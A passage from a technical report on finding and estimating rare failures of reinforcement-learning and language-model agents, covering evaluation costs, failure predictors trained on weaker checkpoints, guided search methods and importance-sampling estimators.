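These agents differ in too many ways to show a trend, and an "incident" in one simulator is not the same as a collision in another. But pN ranges from 2.5 to nearly 50,000, so training does not generally leave p near 1/N. Of the agents in the table, only the selected Humanoid checkpoint needed more testing than training. These results do not guarantee that testing will take little compute, however. Gigaflow's simulated distance between incidents is still far shorter than the distance between fatal crashes for human drivers, and halving the required failure rate doubles the length of the test, whether or not training also takes longer.

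### Language-model agents in dollars

A language-model agent uses a model such as GPT or Claude to carry out a task in many steps, for example by browsing websites or running code. Training and testing such an agent can't be compared by counting episodes, because most of the training consists of predicting text and has no episodes. Their costs can still be compared in money, using the condition p < kc/C.

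In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 21,730 rollouts with nine models on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks in areas such as coding, science and customer service. The rollouts cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each. Training a frontier language model costs $50 million to $100 million, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

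The cost of a $100 million training run would buy about 54 million rollouts at $1.84 each. A test with a 95% chance of seeing a failure therefore costs more than the training when p is below about 5.5 in 100 million, or one in 18 million. This threshold is one in 9 million for a $50 million training run, one in 180 million for a $1 billion run, and one in 180,000 for a company that spends $1 million adapting an existing model.

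The price per rollout varies so much that the average of $1.84 is only a rough guide. Hugging Face lists the cheapest and most expensive runs on each benchmark as of April 2026. On ScienceAgentBench, which has 102 data analysis tasks, a complete run cost between $0.19 and $77. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, where agents fix 50 software problems, it cost between $4 and $1,600. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce 20 machine learning papers from scratch, a run cost about $9,500 including grading.

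Robot experiments can be cheaper. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports more than 470,000 rollouts for just over $120,000 in model fees, or about 25 cents each, not counting other computing costs.

| Test | Cost per rollout | Failure rate at which 3/p rollouts cost $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench, cheapest run | $0.002 | 1 in 18 billion |
| *Toward Agentic Robotics* | $0.25 | 1 in 130 million |
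| Average for Kapoor and colleagues | $1.84 | 1 in 18 million |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini, most expensive run | $32 | 1 in 1 million |
| PaperBench | $475 | 1 in 70,000 |

The most expensive agents also tend to be the ones whose safety matters most, because they run for longer and can do more. For these agents, measuring the risk may start to cost more than training at a failure rate that a company would worry about.

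More recent cost figures also vary. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the cost of 242 agent runs at about $46,000, with a median of roughly $800 to test one agent on eight benchmarks. The study used the leaderboard's own data plus some newer runs, so it confirms the sum but not the underlying prices, although Hugging Face calls it an independent reproduction of the $40,000 figure. *EarlyEval* (September 2026) reported that a single pass through one set of software tasks cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three frontier models.

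The average also depends on which models the testers ran. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. The collection has since grown to 29,923 rollouts and 54 models, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), but many combinations of model and benchmark are missing because they are expensive to run. Researchers also chose the benchmark tasks for their difficulty, while p refers to the mix of tasks in normal use, which may be shorter and cheaper.

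The price of $1.84 per rollout also complicates the comparison with training. A company that tests its own model pays for computing rather than the public price, so its cost could be much lower. But the price doesn't include the work of deciding whether a rollout was dangerous. If a person spent one minute on each of 54 million rollouts, the review would take about 450 working years.

The usual ways of making benchmarks cheaper to run do not help much with measuring rare failures. One method in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* keeps only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. This cuts the number of tasks by a factor of 2 to 3.5 and still ranks agents in nearly the same order. But it removes the tasks that agents almost always complete, and a failure that occurs once in a million rollouts may well occur on one of those tasks.

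Hugging Face also describes cases where evaluation already costs more than training. The Well, a collection of physics simulations, requires researchers to train a new model 80 times, with five settings on each of 16 datasets. Each training run takes 12 hours on a GPU, so the full evaluation takes 960 GPU-hours. For Pythia, a family of small language models with 2,464 saved checkpoints, testing every checkpoint could cost more than the original training. Both evaluations are expensive because they repeat a full training run or test many times, as in the choice between Humanoid checkpoints, and not because failures are rare.

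Frontier models are currently tested far too little for testing to cost more than training. Divided equally among the nine models, the 21,730 rollouts come to about 2,400 each. Even if a model had no dangerous failures in that many rollouts, the rule of three would only show that its failure rate was below about one in 800. Hugging Face estimates that repeating every test eight times would raise the total cost to $320,000, which would lower the bound to about one in 6,400. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* is concerned with failure rates of one in a billion. At that rate, a 95% chance of seeing a single failure would take 3 billion rollouts. At $1.84 each, they would cost $5.5 billion, or 55 times the $100 million cost of training.

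## How are failure-causing initial conditions found?

A tester who can choose the initial condition could search for failures by changing the agent's starting pose slightly, keeping the change if the agent came closer to failing, and repeating. This search requires a measure of how close the agent came to failing in each episode. When an agent fails once in 110,000 episodes, almost every pose leads to success, even after a small change, so a tester who sees only whether the agent failed can't tell which changes bring a failure closer.

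A model that predicts the chance of failure from each pose would let testers find the poses that cause failures, but it needs examples of failures to learn from. Collecting a few hundred from the finished Humanoid agent would take tens of millions of random episodes, and a tester who could run that many would find failures without the model.

### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues took their examples from the agent's training, when it was weaker and failed more often. For each training episode, they logged the initial condition, how far training had progressed, how much exploration noise the algorithm added to the agent's actions, and whether the agent failed. They then trained a neural network, the failure predictor, to estimate the chance of failure from the first three.

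The predictor's training data come from the last 150,000 episodes of the agent's training for Driving and the last 200,000 for Humanoid. A Humanoid agent early in training falls from almost any pose, so its falls are little help in identifying which poses are difficult. The predictor takes the training stage and the amount of noise as inputs, so a tester can set them to match the agent under test even though most of the data come from earlier versions.

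A simplified case shows why weaker agents help. Let θ stand for the version of the agent, and suppose the chance of failure is a product of two factors:

f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ)

Here g(x) is the difficulty of initial condition x, which is the same for every version, and h(θ) is how prone a version is to failure in general. If an early version fails once in 1,000 episodes and the finished agent once in 100,000, then running each for 100,000 episodes produces about 100 failures for learning g from the early version and about one from the finished agent.

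The value of h for the finished agent is still hard to learn, because it depends on those rare failures. But a search doesn't need it, because changing h multiplies every prediction for that agent by the same number. The riskiest initial condition stays at the top of the ranking whether its predicted risk is 50% or 0.5%. An error in h also cancels out when the tester uses the predictor to estimate the failure probability p.

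Real agents do not fit this formula exactly, since training can remove one weakness and leave another. A neural network can learn some of these differences if the data contain enough failures. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the finished agent's failures look nothing like those of the weaker agents.

In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much failures change during training. They took situations from three agents' training logs and reran the finished agents on them. The tasks were parking a car, keeping a simulated humanoid upright, and DonkeyCar, in which an agent steers a car around a track using camera images. Their counts imply that about 60% of the recorded failures in Parking and Humanoid had become successes, and about 40% in DonkeyCar. The agents also failed in some situations they had previously handled. In Humanoid,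 406 situations changed from success to failure and 439 from failure to success. Some of these changes may be due to exploration noise during training or to chance.

Past failures helped predict where the finished agent would fail. In Parking, it failed again in about 40% of the situations with a recorded failure, compared with 1.4% of all the situations that Xu and colleagues reran.

### Predicting from similar poses

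The Driving predictor is a small neural network with four layers of 32 units. Failures were scarcer in Humanoid, so Uesato and colleagues used a method that compares each new pose with the most similar ones in the training data.

A network first converts every pose into 16 numbers, and the predictor finds the 32 training examples whose numbers are closest to those of the new pose. Each of these neighbours gets a weight

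w = e^(−d²/2)

where d is its distance from the new pose. The weight is close to 1 for a near neighbour and close to 0 for a distant one. The predicted chance of failure is

(b + F) / (2b + W)

where W is the total weight of all 32 neighbours, F is the weight of those that ended in failure, and b is a constant that the predictor learns.

Suppose b is 0.1. If all 32 neighbours are very close and none of them fell, the prediction is 0.1/32.2, or about 0.3%. If one of them fell, it rises to 3.4%. If the new pose is unlike anything in the training data, all the weights are near zero and the prediction is about 50%. Unfamiliar poses therefore get high predicted risk, and the search tends to test them.

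### Choosing which situations to test

If the predictor were perfect, the fastest way to find a failure would be to repeatedly test the initial condition with the highest predicted chance of failure. A real predictor's highest prediction may be wrong, so a tester who kept returning to that initial condition might never see a failure.

Uesato and colleagues therefore used a simple procedure that keeps changing the candidates:

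1. Draw n initial conditions at random from P_X, the distribution in normal use.
2. Score all of them with the failure predictor, which requires no episodes.
3. Run the agent from the one with the highest score.
4. If the agent succeeds, draw n new initial conditions and repeat.

They set n to 1,000 for Driving and 10,000 for Humanoid.

The search can be at most n times as fast as random testing. Among n random candidates, the expected number that would lead to failure is np, so the chosen one can't fail with a probability above np. For a Humanoid agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes, even a perfect predictor would need about 11 episodes on average to find a failure when n is 10,000.

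### Results on Driving and Humanoid

The table shows the expected number of episodes to the first failure. Each cell gives the median across five separately trained agents, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Failure predictor, a tenth of the usual n | 23 (4–61) | 173 (57–220) |
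| Failure predictor, usual n | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |
| Failure predictor, ten times the usual n | 3 (2–6) | 11 (7–25) |

With the usual n, the search took 198 times fewer episodes than random testing for the median Driving agent and 3,100 times fewer for the median Humanoid agent. The smallest gains were 65-fold for any Driving agent and 2,100-fold for any Humanoid agent. Uesato and colleagues measured the random rates with 5 million episodes per agent, which produced only about 45 failures for the median Humanoid agent. The figure of 3,100 could therefore be off by about 30%, which is small compared with the gain.

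The humanoid still fell only about once every 33 episodes, staying upright in 97% of the tests, even though each test used the pose that the predictor rated riskiest out of 10,000. A search with such an inaccurate predictor can be very effective because random testing finds failures far less often.

Uesato and colleagues did not tune n, the number of candidates, before the main experiment, and the search beat random testing by a wide margin at all three values. In Humanoid, the search needed 173 episodes with n at 1,000, not far above the minimum of 110 for that n. With n at 100,000 it needed 11, compared with a minimum of about 1. The main limit was therefore the number of candidates when n was small and the predictor's errors when n was large.

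The savings in time are smaller than the savings in episodes. In Driving, the expected time to a failure fell from 2.7 hours to 1.1 minutes, and in Humanoid from 77 hours to 6 minutes. Training the predictor took another 5 minutes for Driving and 70 minutes for Humanoid. Including training, the search was 27 times faster than random testing in Driving and 61 times faster in Humanoid.

Each Humanoid test took about 11 seconds instead of 2.5, presumably because the computer had to score 10,000 poses first. Training the predictor took another 70 minutes, enough time to run about 1,700 random episodes. If an agent fails more than once in 1,700 episodes, random testing would usually find a failure before the predictor was ready. The extra computing matters much less for a physical robot or car, where running an episode costs far more than the computing.

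### Replaying failures from training

A much simpler way to use the training log is to rerun the agent from every initial condition that led to a failure in training. Uesato and colleagues started with the failures that happened under the least exploration noise, taking the most recent of those first. If the agent succeeded in every rerun, they switched to random testing.

In Humanoid, replay took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, 11 times fewer than random testing. The workshop version of *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* reports a median 300-fold advantage for the predictor over replay. For one of the five Humanoid agents, replay found no failures, and the expected total rose to 220,000 episodes, more than random testing needed for any of the agents. That agent had learned to handle every situation where it had previously failed, but it still failed in others.

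Replay did not help in Driving. Because the agents had trained on harder tracks, fewer than 20 of the training failures were on tracks that could also occur in testing, and the finished agents did not fail on any of those tracks. The predictor could still learn from failures on the harder tracks, for instance that a certain combination of bends is dangerous, and apply what it learned to easier tracks with similar bends.

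### Who has the training data?

The 33 episodes do not include the 200,000 training episodes from which the Humanoid predictor learned. A developer has to run those episodes anyway to train the agent, so the only extra work is saving their initial conditions and outcomes.

A regulator or a customer may have only the finished agent. If the developer also supplied earlier checkpoints, an outside tester could run them to produce a similar log. But for Humanoid, the log's 200,000 episodes are nearly twice as many as random testing needs to find one failure, so producing it would save episodes only from the second failure onward. In Driving, where random testing finds a failure every 1,000 episodes, producing the 150,000-episode log would save episodes only after about 150 failures.

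An outside tester with no access to weaker agents can't use this method. The tester could train agents from scratch, but those agents might not fail in the same way as the developer's. Access to training logs and checkpoints can therefore matter as much as access to the agent itself.

### Searching with the predictor

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, also trained a predictor on the training log, but they used it to modify situations step by step. The predictor outputs a number between 0 and 1 rather than the yes-or-no result of an episode, so its output can rise slightly when a situation becomes slightly harder. Their tool, Indago, can therefore keep improving a test without running the agent.

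One version of Indago uses hill climbing. It can start from a situation in which the agent failed during training. It calculates how strongly each parameter affects the predicted risk, changes the most influential one in the direction that raises the risk, and repeats. In a parking task, an agent that has learned to reach a space it once failed to reach might fail again if the car starts facing the opposite way. Another version uses a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates a group of situations. Indago runs the agent only on the final result.

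Biagiola and Tonella compared Indago with the 2018 method of drawing many candidates and testing the riskiest. Indago found 50% more failures overall across parking, humanoid walking and driving tasks, and the failures were more varied. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) gives Indago a second goal of making the tests differ from one another.

However, Xu and colleagues' comparison gives a less clear result. They allowed each method 50 tests and counted only failures in situations not already recorded as failures in the training log. Indago often starts from recorded failures, so without this rule it could score well by finding those again. The table shows the average number of new failures over ten runs.

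| How the classifier chose the 50 tests | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores among 3,000 random candidates | 2.0 | 11.6 | 4.2 |
| Genetic algorithm | 5.4 | 9.4 | 0.4 |
| Hill climbing | 4.8 | 10.8 | 5.7 |

Modifying situations more than doubled the number of new failures found in Parking. It did not help in Humanoid, and in DonkeyCar the genetic algorithm found almost no new failures. Xu and colleagues say that methods that start from recorded failures did poorly in DonkeyCar because they used much of their testing budget on failures already in the log.

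Xu and colleagues propose DreamTest, a method meant to get more information out of each training episode. The classifier learns only from the initial condition and the final outcome. DreamTest also uses what the agent saw and did at each step to train a world model, a neural network that predicts how an episode will unfold. Given a new initial condition, DreamTest uses this model to simulate several episodes and estimates how likely they are to end in failure.

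When each method averaged ten models and tested the highest-ranked candidates, DreamTest found 6.6 new failures in Parking, compared with 2.7 for the classifier. In Humanoid it found 21.5 compared with 14.3, and in DonkeyCar 12.2 compared with 6.4. Better predictions can therefore increase the number of failures found without more test episodes. But DreamTest depends even more than the classifier on the developer's records, because it needs every step of every logged episode.

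Methods that modify situations freely also lose an advantage of the 2018 search, which draws every candidate from P_X. Indago keeps its tests within the developers' limits for a valid situation, but it doesn't account for how often each situation occurs in normal use, so the failures it finds can be possible but extremely unlikely.

### Using a score for danger

In some tasks, testers can measure how close an agent came to failing as well as whether it failed. For example, a car that misses another by a few centimetres has come closer to crashing than one on an empty road. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, measured this closeness by the time to collision, the time two vehicles would take to collide if they continued as they were. An episode's danger score was its lowest time to collision, and the episode counted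 as dangerous if the score fell below a set threshold.

Their simulation reproduced about 2 km of a Californian motorway, with the car under test and five other vehicles. The search could adjust the vehicles' starting positions, directions and speeds, and 404 numbers in the neural network that controlled the other drivers. This gave the tester more control than the DeepMind experiments did.

O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which first draws a batch of situations from their usual distribution and runs them. It then selects the most dangerous, for example the worst 1%, and shifts the distribution to make similar situations more likely. The next batch comes from the new distribution and is more dangerous on average. After many rounds, the method reaches situations that would almost never have appeared in the first batch. It can start without any crashes, because some episodes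 in every batch are more dangerous than others.

In the final distribution, other vehicles tended to box in the car under test, and those behind it were about 20% faster. This distribution produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous episodes as random testing for a driving system that used lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, and up to 18 times as many for a system that also used camera images.

These gains leave out the episodes used to find the distribution. For the lidar system, O'Kelly and colleagues ran 100 rounds of 5,000 episodes before the 100,000-episode test. Random testing with all 600,000 episodes would have produced six times as many dangerous episodes as random testing with 100,000, which is within the range that the cross-entropy method achieved. The later search rounds also produced dangerous episodes, so the search was not wasted, but the net saving was modest at best. The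 saving was large for the camera system, where they reused the settings they had already tuned and needed only 20 rounds of 1,000 episodes before a test of 50,000.

Multilevel splitting uses a danger score differently. The tester sets a series of increasingly dangerous thresholds. Whenever a run passes one, the method makes several copies of the run, varies them slightly and continues from there. If one run in ten passes each threshold, five thresholds are enough to reach an event with a probability of one in 100,000, although each stage only has to sample a one-in-ten event.

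Both methods depend on the score reflecting the failures that matter. O'Kelly and colleagues measured the time to collision from the centre of the car. A car is narrower than it is long, so another vehicle can get closer to its centre from the side than from the front or back. Sideswipes therefore received the most dangerous scores, and the search produced many of them.

Uesato and colleagues did not compare their predictor with such methods because their agents' failures were binary. In Humanoid, where failure means that the head drops below 0.7 metres, the lowest head height in each episode could in principle have served as a danger score. It might not have helped much, though, because a robot that keeps its balance may stay at nearly the same height from any starting pose.

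A continuous score can do worse in practice than a yes-or-no label. Xu and colleagues also tested a predictor trained on a measure of how severe each failure was. When both predictors ranked the same number of candidates, the severity predictor found fewer new failures than the yes-or-no classifier in all three tasks: 1.2 against 2.0 in Parking, 9.3 against 11.6 in Humanoid and 3.8 against 4.2 in DonkeyCar. The differences in Humanoid and DonkeyCar are small compared with the variation between runs.

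### Spreading out the tests

Priority Random Testing, the method in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, assumes that failures form clusters, so an agent that passes one test will probably pass similar ones, and the next test should be very different. The method also relies on a person to say which situations are likely to be hard. It doesn't need a training log or a danger score.

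In one dimension, the value farthest from all earlier tests is easy to find. If the possible values run from 0 to 1 and the tester has tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the next test is 1, which is 0.3 from the nearest earlier test. The midpoint of the widest gap between tests, 0.5, is only 0.2 from the nearest. With many dimensions, finding the most distant point takes too much computation, so the method chooses one value at a time, starting with the dimension that has the widest gap. After each choice, it keeps only the earlier tests that are close to the chosen value and looks for the widest gap among them.

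This procedure tends to try extreme values early, which helps when extreme situations are the hardest. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a fast start makes the task harder. In Mountain Car, however, the agent must build up enough speed to drive out of a valley, and the researchers expected a stationary start near the bottom to be the hardest. They therefore rearranged the scale so that the procedure tried middle values first.

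The study compared the method with random testing and four other guided methods on agents that failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random tests. MDPFuzz and CureFuzz repeatedly modify earlier tests, favouring those that led to low rewards or unfamiliar results. QD also uses reward as a guide, but evolves a varied collection of tests. G-Model trains a generative model to produce new tests. The table shows the average number of tests to the first failure over 20 repetitions.

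| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| QD | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

Priority Random Testing found the first failure with 58% to 87% fewer tests than random testing. The 58% figure, for the Humanoid agent, is probably too high. That agent failed 112 times in 100,000 random tests, so random testing should need about 893 tests on average to find a failure. Its measured average of 1,261 tests over 20 repetitions was probably high by chance. Compared with 893, Priority Random Testing needed about 41% fewer tests.

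The human guesses were fairly accurate. In Mountain Car, though, the failures were some distance up the slope from the bottom of the valley, which helps explain why the method needed 444 tests there. Across agents trained with different algorithms, many failures clustered in the predicted regions, which suggests that the difficulty came mainly from the task. Other failures were isolated points elsewhere, which the method could find only through its evenly spread tests.

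### When guided search does no better than random testing

The other four guided methods all needed more tests than random testing in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. Most of the differences in Lunar Lander are small enough to be due to chance, since random testing's average over 20 repetitions has a standard error of about 22%. In Cart Pole, however, MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and QD needed more than three times as many tests as random testing.

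The rewards explain much of this. In Cart Pole, every successful episode earns exactly 500 points, so the reward doesn't show which successes were close to failure. In Lunar Lander, some starting situations in the middle of the range earn low rewards even though the agent lands safely, which draws the search away from the real failures. In Mountain Car, starting situations around the failures earn low rewards, and MDPFuzz found a failure after only 96 tests.

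Even that result excludes the 2,000 random tests that the researchers gave MDPFuzz and CureFuzz beforehand, all of which the agent had passed. With these included, MDPFuzz needed about 2,100 tests in Mountain Car, almost the same as random testing. At the failure rates in this study, collecting 2,000 successes would also produce one to five failures on average, so a tester who wanted only one failure would probably have found it before the guided search started.

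The researchers also point out that many guided methods aim to find as many failures as possible. After finding one failure, such a method can quickly find others nearby, which the number of tests to the first failure does not measure. But in the study by Xu and colleagues, MDPFuzz also did poorly when failures were counted. In Parking, 50 tests found an average of 0.5 new failures with MDPFuzz, 0.7 with a simpler version of it, and 0.5 with random testing.

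In Parking, choosing tests with a classifier, as in the 2018 method, found 2.0 failures, compared with 0.5 for random testing. That is a fourfold gain, far below the 198-fold gain in the 2018 Driving experiment. The classifier had much less to learn from in Parking, since its log contained only 132 failures in about 5,100 episodes. There were enough candidates to choose from. If the agent fails in about 1.4% of situations, 3,000 random candidates contain about 40 failures, and a perfect predictor would have put nearly all of them among the 50 tests.

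These later experiments also used agents that failed far more often than the 2018 Humanoid agent. If an agent fails in 1.4% of episodes, random testing finds a failure about every 70 episodes, so no method can improve on it by more than a factor of about 70. The fourfold gain in Parking shows that a predictor can be much less useful than it was in 2018, but tests on an agent that fails this often cannot show whether a 3,000-fold gain would carry over to other agents that fail once in 100,000 episodes.

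## How can deliberately chosen tests still give an unbiased failure rate?

In the 2018 Humanoid experiment, guided search made the agent fall in about one of every 33 tests, but in normal use the same agent falls only once in 110,000 episodes. Reporting the share of failed tests as the failure probability p would overstate p by a factor of more than 3,000.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes how guided tests found failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where random testing had found none. The share of failures in such tests depends mostly on how hard the tests are. To turn that share into a failure rate, the tester also has to know how often each situation occurs in normal use.

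Suppose one racetrack in 100 has a hairpin bend, and a car crashes on 10% of those tracks and on 0.1% of the others. Its overall failure probability is 0.199%. A tester who runs half of 1,000 tests on hairpin tracks can expect 50 crashes there and 0.5 on the other tracks. The raw crash rate is therefore about 5%, which is about 25 times too high. But hairpin tracks are 50 times as common in this test as in normal use, so each crash on them should count as 1/50. The other tracks are about half as common as normal, so each crash there should count as 1.98. The weighted total is 50 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 1.98 = 1.99 crashes in 1,000 tests, which gives 0.199% again.

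### The importance-sampling estimator

Importance sampling applies this correction to every initial condition separately. The tester draws initial conditions from a proposal distribution Q instead of the normal distribution P_X, and gives each one the weight

W(x) = P_X(x) / Q(x)

After n episodes, the estimate of p is the average weighted outcome:

P̂ = (1/n) Σ W(Xₜ) c(Xₜ, Zₜ)

As before, c is the failure indicator and Z the hidden randomness. To see that the estimate is right on average, take a single test. Averaging over Z with x fixed replaces c by f(x), the chance of failure from x. Averaging over the tester's choice of x then gives

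E[W(X) c(X, Z)] = Σ Q(x) · (P_X(x) / Q(x)) · f(x) = Σ P_X(x) f(x) = p

The sums run over all initial conditions and become integrals when x varies continuously. Q cancels, so the estimate is unbiased for any proposal, including one based on a bad failure predictor. The tester also doesn't need to know how Z behaves, as long as Z behaves the same way in the test as in normal use.

The cancellation requires Q(x) to be above zero wherever P_X(x) f(x) is above zero. A tester may leave out situations in which the agent never fails, but if the proposal leaves out any situation in which the agent can fail, the estimate misses those failures and is too low on average. *Metamodel-based importance sampling for the simulation of rare events* (2011) gives the same condition for engineering structures.

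Unbiasedness is a weak guarantee, however. It means that the average over many repetitions of the whole test would equal p, and a single test can still be far off. The search procedure of 2018, which tests the riskiest of n random candidates, shows how bad this can get. It draws an initial condition x with probability

Q(x) = n F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ P_X(x)

where F(x) is the share of normal situations with a lower predicted risk. With 10,000 candidates, a pose of middling predicted risk would have a weight about 3,000 digits long. The weighted average of the search results would formally be unbiased, but in practice such a pose would never come up and the estimate would leave out its failures. Estimating p therefore needs a different way of choosing tests.

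### The square-root rule

A good proposal makes the estimate vary as little as possible from one repetition to the next. The variance of P̂ is (M − p²)/n, where M is the average of the squared weighted outcome. Since c is 0 or 1, c² equals c, and

M = Σ Q(x) · (P_X(x) / Q(x))² · f(x) = Σ P_X(x)² f(x) / Q(x)

Only M depends on the proposal. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives its smallest possible value. For any two lists of numbers a and b,

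(Σ ab)² ≤ (Σ a²)(Σ b²)

with equality only if a is proportional to b. Let a = P_X √f / √Q and b = √Q. Then ab is P_X √f, the sum of a² is M, and the sum of b² is 1, because the probabilities in Q add up to 1. The inequality becomes

(E[√f(X)])² ≤ M

where X follows the normal distribution P_X. The left side doesn't depend on Q, so no proposal can push M below it. M reaches this minimum when P_X √f / √Q is proportional to √Q, which means

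Q(x) ∝ P_X(x) √f(x)

If two situations are equally common but one is 100 times as likely to cause a failure, the tester should choose that one 10 times as often.

Testing in proportion to risk, so that a situation 100 times as risky is chosen 100 times as often, is no better than random testing if the agent has at least a tiny chance of failing everywhere. Putting Q ∝ P_X f into the formula for M gives p times the share of situations in which failure is possible. If that share is 1, M equals p, exactly as in random testing. The tester would see many more failures, but would visit low-risk situations so seldom that a failure in one of them would carry an enormous weight. More generally, a proposal proportional to P_X f^α gives M = E[f^α] · E[f^(1−α)]. Random testing is α = 0, testing in proportion to risk is α = 1, and the best value is α = 1/2.

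The square root matters only because of the hidden randomness Z. If the initial condition fully determines the outcome, f is always 0 or 1 and equals its own square root. The best proposal then contains only the situations that lead to failure, in their normal proportions, and each has a weight of exactly p. Every test fails, so a single episode gives p with no variance. A tester can only approximate this proposal, because its formula has p in the denominator, as *Metamodel-based importance sampling* points out. When outcomes are partly random, some variance remains even under the best proposal, because the tester can't choose Z.

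*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* proves the square-root rule for outcomes that are either failure or success and calls the general case an open question. Chen and Choe had already answered it in *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models* (2017). If an episode can have any numerical outcome, such as the cost of the damage, the best proposal is proportional to P_X times the square root of the average squared outcome from x. For outcomes of 0 and 1, that average is f(x), which gives the square-root rule.

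### The 2018 procedure

Uesato and colleagues put the rule into practice by using the failure predictor, trained on weaker agents, in place of the unknown f. Write f̂(x) for its prediction. The procedure has six steps:

1. Draw an initial condition x from P_X.
2. Accept it with probability f̂(x)^α. If it isn't accepted, go back to step 1.
3. Run the agent from x.
4. If the agent fails, add 1/f̂(x)^α to a running total S.
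5. Repeat until T episodes are complete.
6. Draw a much larger number of initial conditions from P_X, without running the agent, and calculate the average A of f̂^α over them. The estimate of p is A × S / T.

With α = 1/2, a pose with a predicted risk of 1% has a 10% chance of acceptance, and one with a predicted risk of 0.01% has a 1% chance. The accepted poses therefore follow a distribution proportional to P_X √f̂. Dividing by the average of √f̂ over normal situations, which step 6 estimates, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight of an accepted pose is this average divided by √f̂(x).

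Step 6 uses only the predictor, so the tester can take many draws and make A very accurate. The small error that remains causes no bias, because A is right on average and independent of the test results, so the average of A × S / T is still p. A common shortcut is to divide the weighted failures by the sum of the weights instead. He and colleagues point out that this gives a ratio of two random sums, which in general isn't exactly unbiased for a finite sample.

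The predictor must never output zero for a situation in which the agent can fail, because the tester would never accept that situation. The constant b in the Humanoid predictor's formula keeps every prediction positive. Uesato and colleagues also left α adjustable, since the best value for a perfect predictor need not be best for a flawed one. They suggest that a larger α may work better when the predictor overestimates risk, and a smaller one when it underestimates risk.

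Chen and Choe learn the proposal from the system under test. They use part of the budget for a pilot sample, estimate from it how risk varies with x, and draw the remaining samples from the improved proposal. Their case study is a wind turbine simulator that takes about a minute to simulate ten minutes of operation, while the engineers want to know the probability of failure over 50 years. For a simple model of the risk, they find that the best pilot size grows in proportion to n^(2/3). If the constant of proportionality is 1, a budget of 500,000 episodes leaves about 6,300 for the pilot. The Humanoid agent would have a 94% chance of passing all of them, leaving no failures to learn from. The 2018 method uses weaker agents in place of this pilot.

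Uesato and colleagues run each accepted initial condition once. *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models* (2018) describes an estimator that runs each one several times, which averages out some of the hidden randomness. But for a given proposal and a fixed number of episodes, using a new initial condition for each episode is at least as informative as repeating each one equally often, because it also averages out the differences between initial conditions.

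### The largest possible saving

Random testing has M = p, so its variance is (p − p²)/n. The smallest variance that any proposal can achieve is ((E[√f])² − p²)/n. When failures are rare and no situation leads to failure with near certainty, the p² terms are small, and the best proposal reduces the number of episodes needed for a given variance by a factor of about

p / (E[√f])²

Suppose that 99.9% of situations have a failure chance of 10⁻⁸ and the other 0.1% have a failure chance of 10⁻². Then

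p = 0.999 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.001 × 10⁻² ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁵

E[√f] = 0.999 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.001 × 10⁻¹ ≈ 2.0 × 10⁻⁴

and the saving is 1.001 × 10⁻⁵ / (4.0 × 10⁻⁸), or about 250-fold.

If every situation is equally risky, as it is for one of the two agents compared at the start of the report, then f equals p everywhere. In that case (E[√f])² is also p, so the saving is a factor of exactly 1, which means no saving.

The saving can shrink long before that point. In the table, the risky 0.1% of situations stay the same, and only the chance of failure in the rest changes.

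| Chance of failure in the other 99.9% | Failure probability p | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ | about 1,000-fold |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 250-fold |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.10 × 10⁻⁵ | 9-fold |
| 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9-fold |
| 10⁻² | 10⁻² | none |

Raising the chance of failure in ordinary situations from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ increases p by only 10%, but it cuts the saving from 250-fold to 9-fold. Those failures could occur in almost any situation, so the tester has to sample nearly the whole range to measure them.

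Variance is also a crude measure of how well a testing method works. In the 250-fold example, half of the tests are in ordinary situations, which account for only 0.1% of p. About 76,000 tests are enough to get within 10% of p in 95% of evaluations, compared with 38 million random tests, so by that standard the reduction is about 500-fold. The reduction calculated from the variance is smaller because, in one evaluation out of 2,600, a test in an ordinary situation ends in failure and makes the estimate more than three times p.

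### Measured savings

Uesato and colleagues measured reliability directly instead of relying on the variance. They repeated each evaluation many times and counted how often it produced a factor-3 estimate. The table shows how many episodes each method needed to produce one 95% of the time.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Guided estimator | 750 | 15,000 |
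| Saving | 15-fold | 34-fold |
| Guided test as a share of one learner's training | 0.3% | 5.5% |

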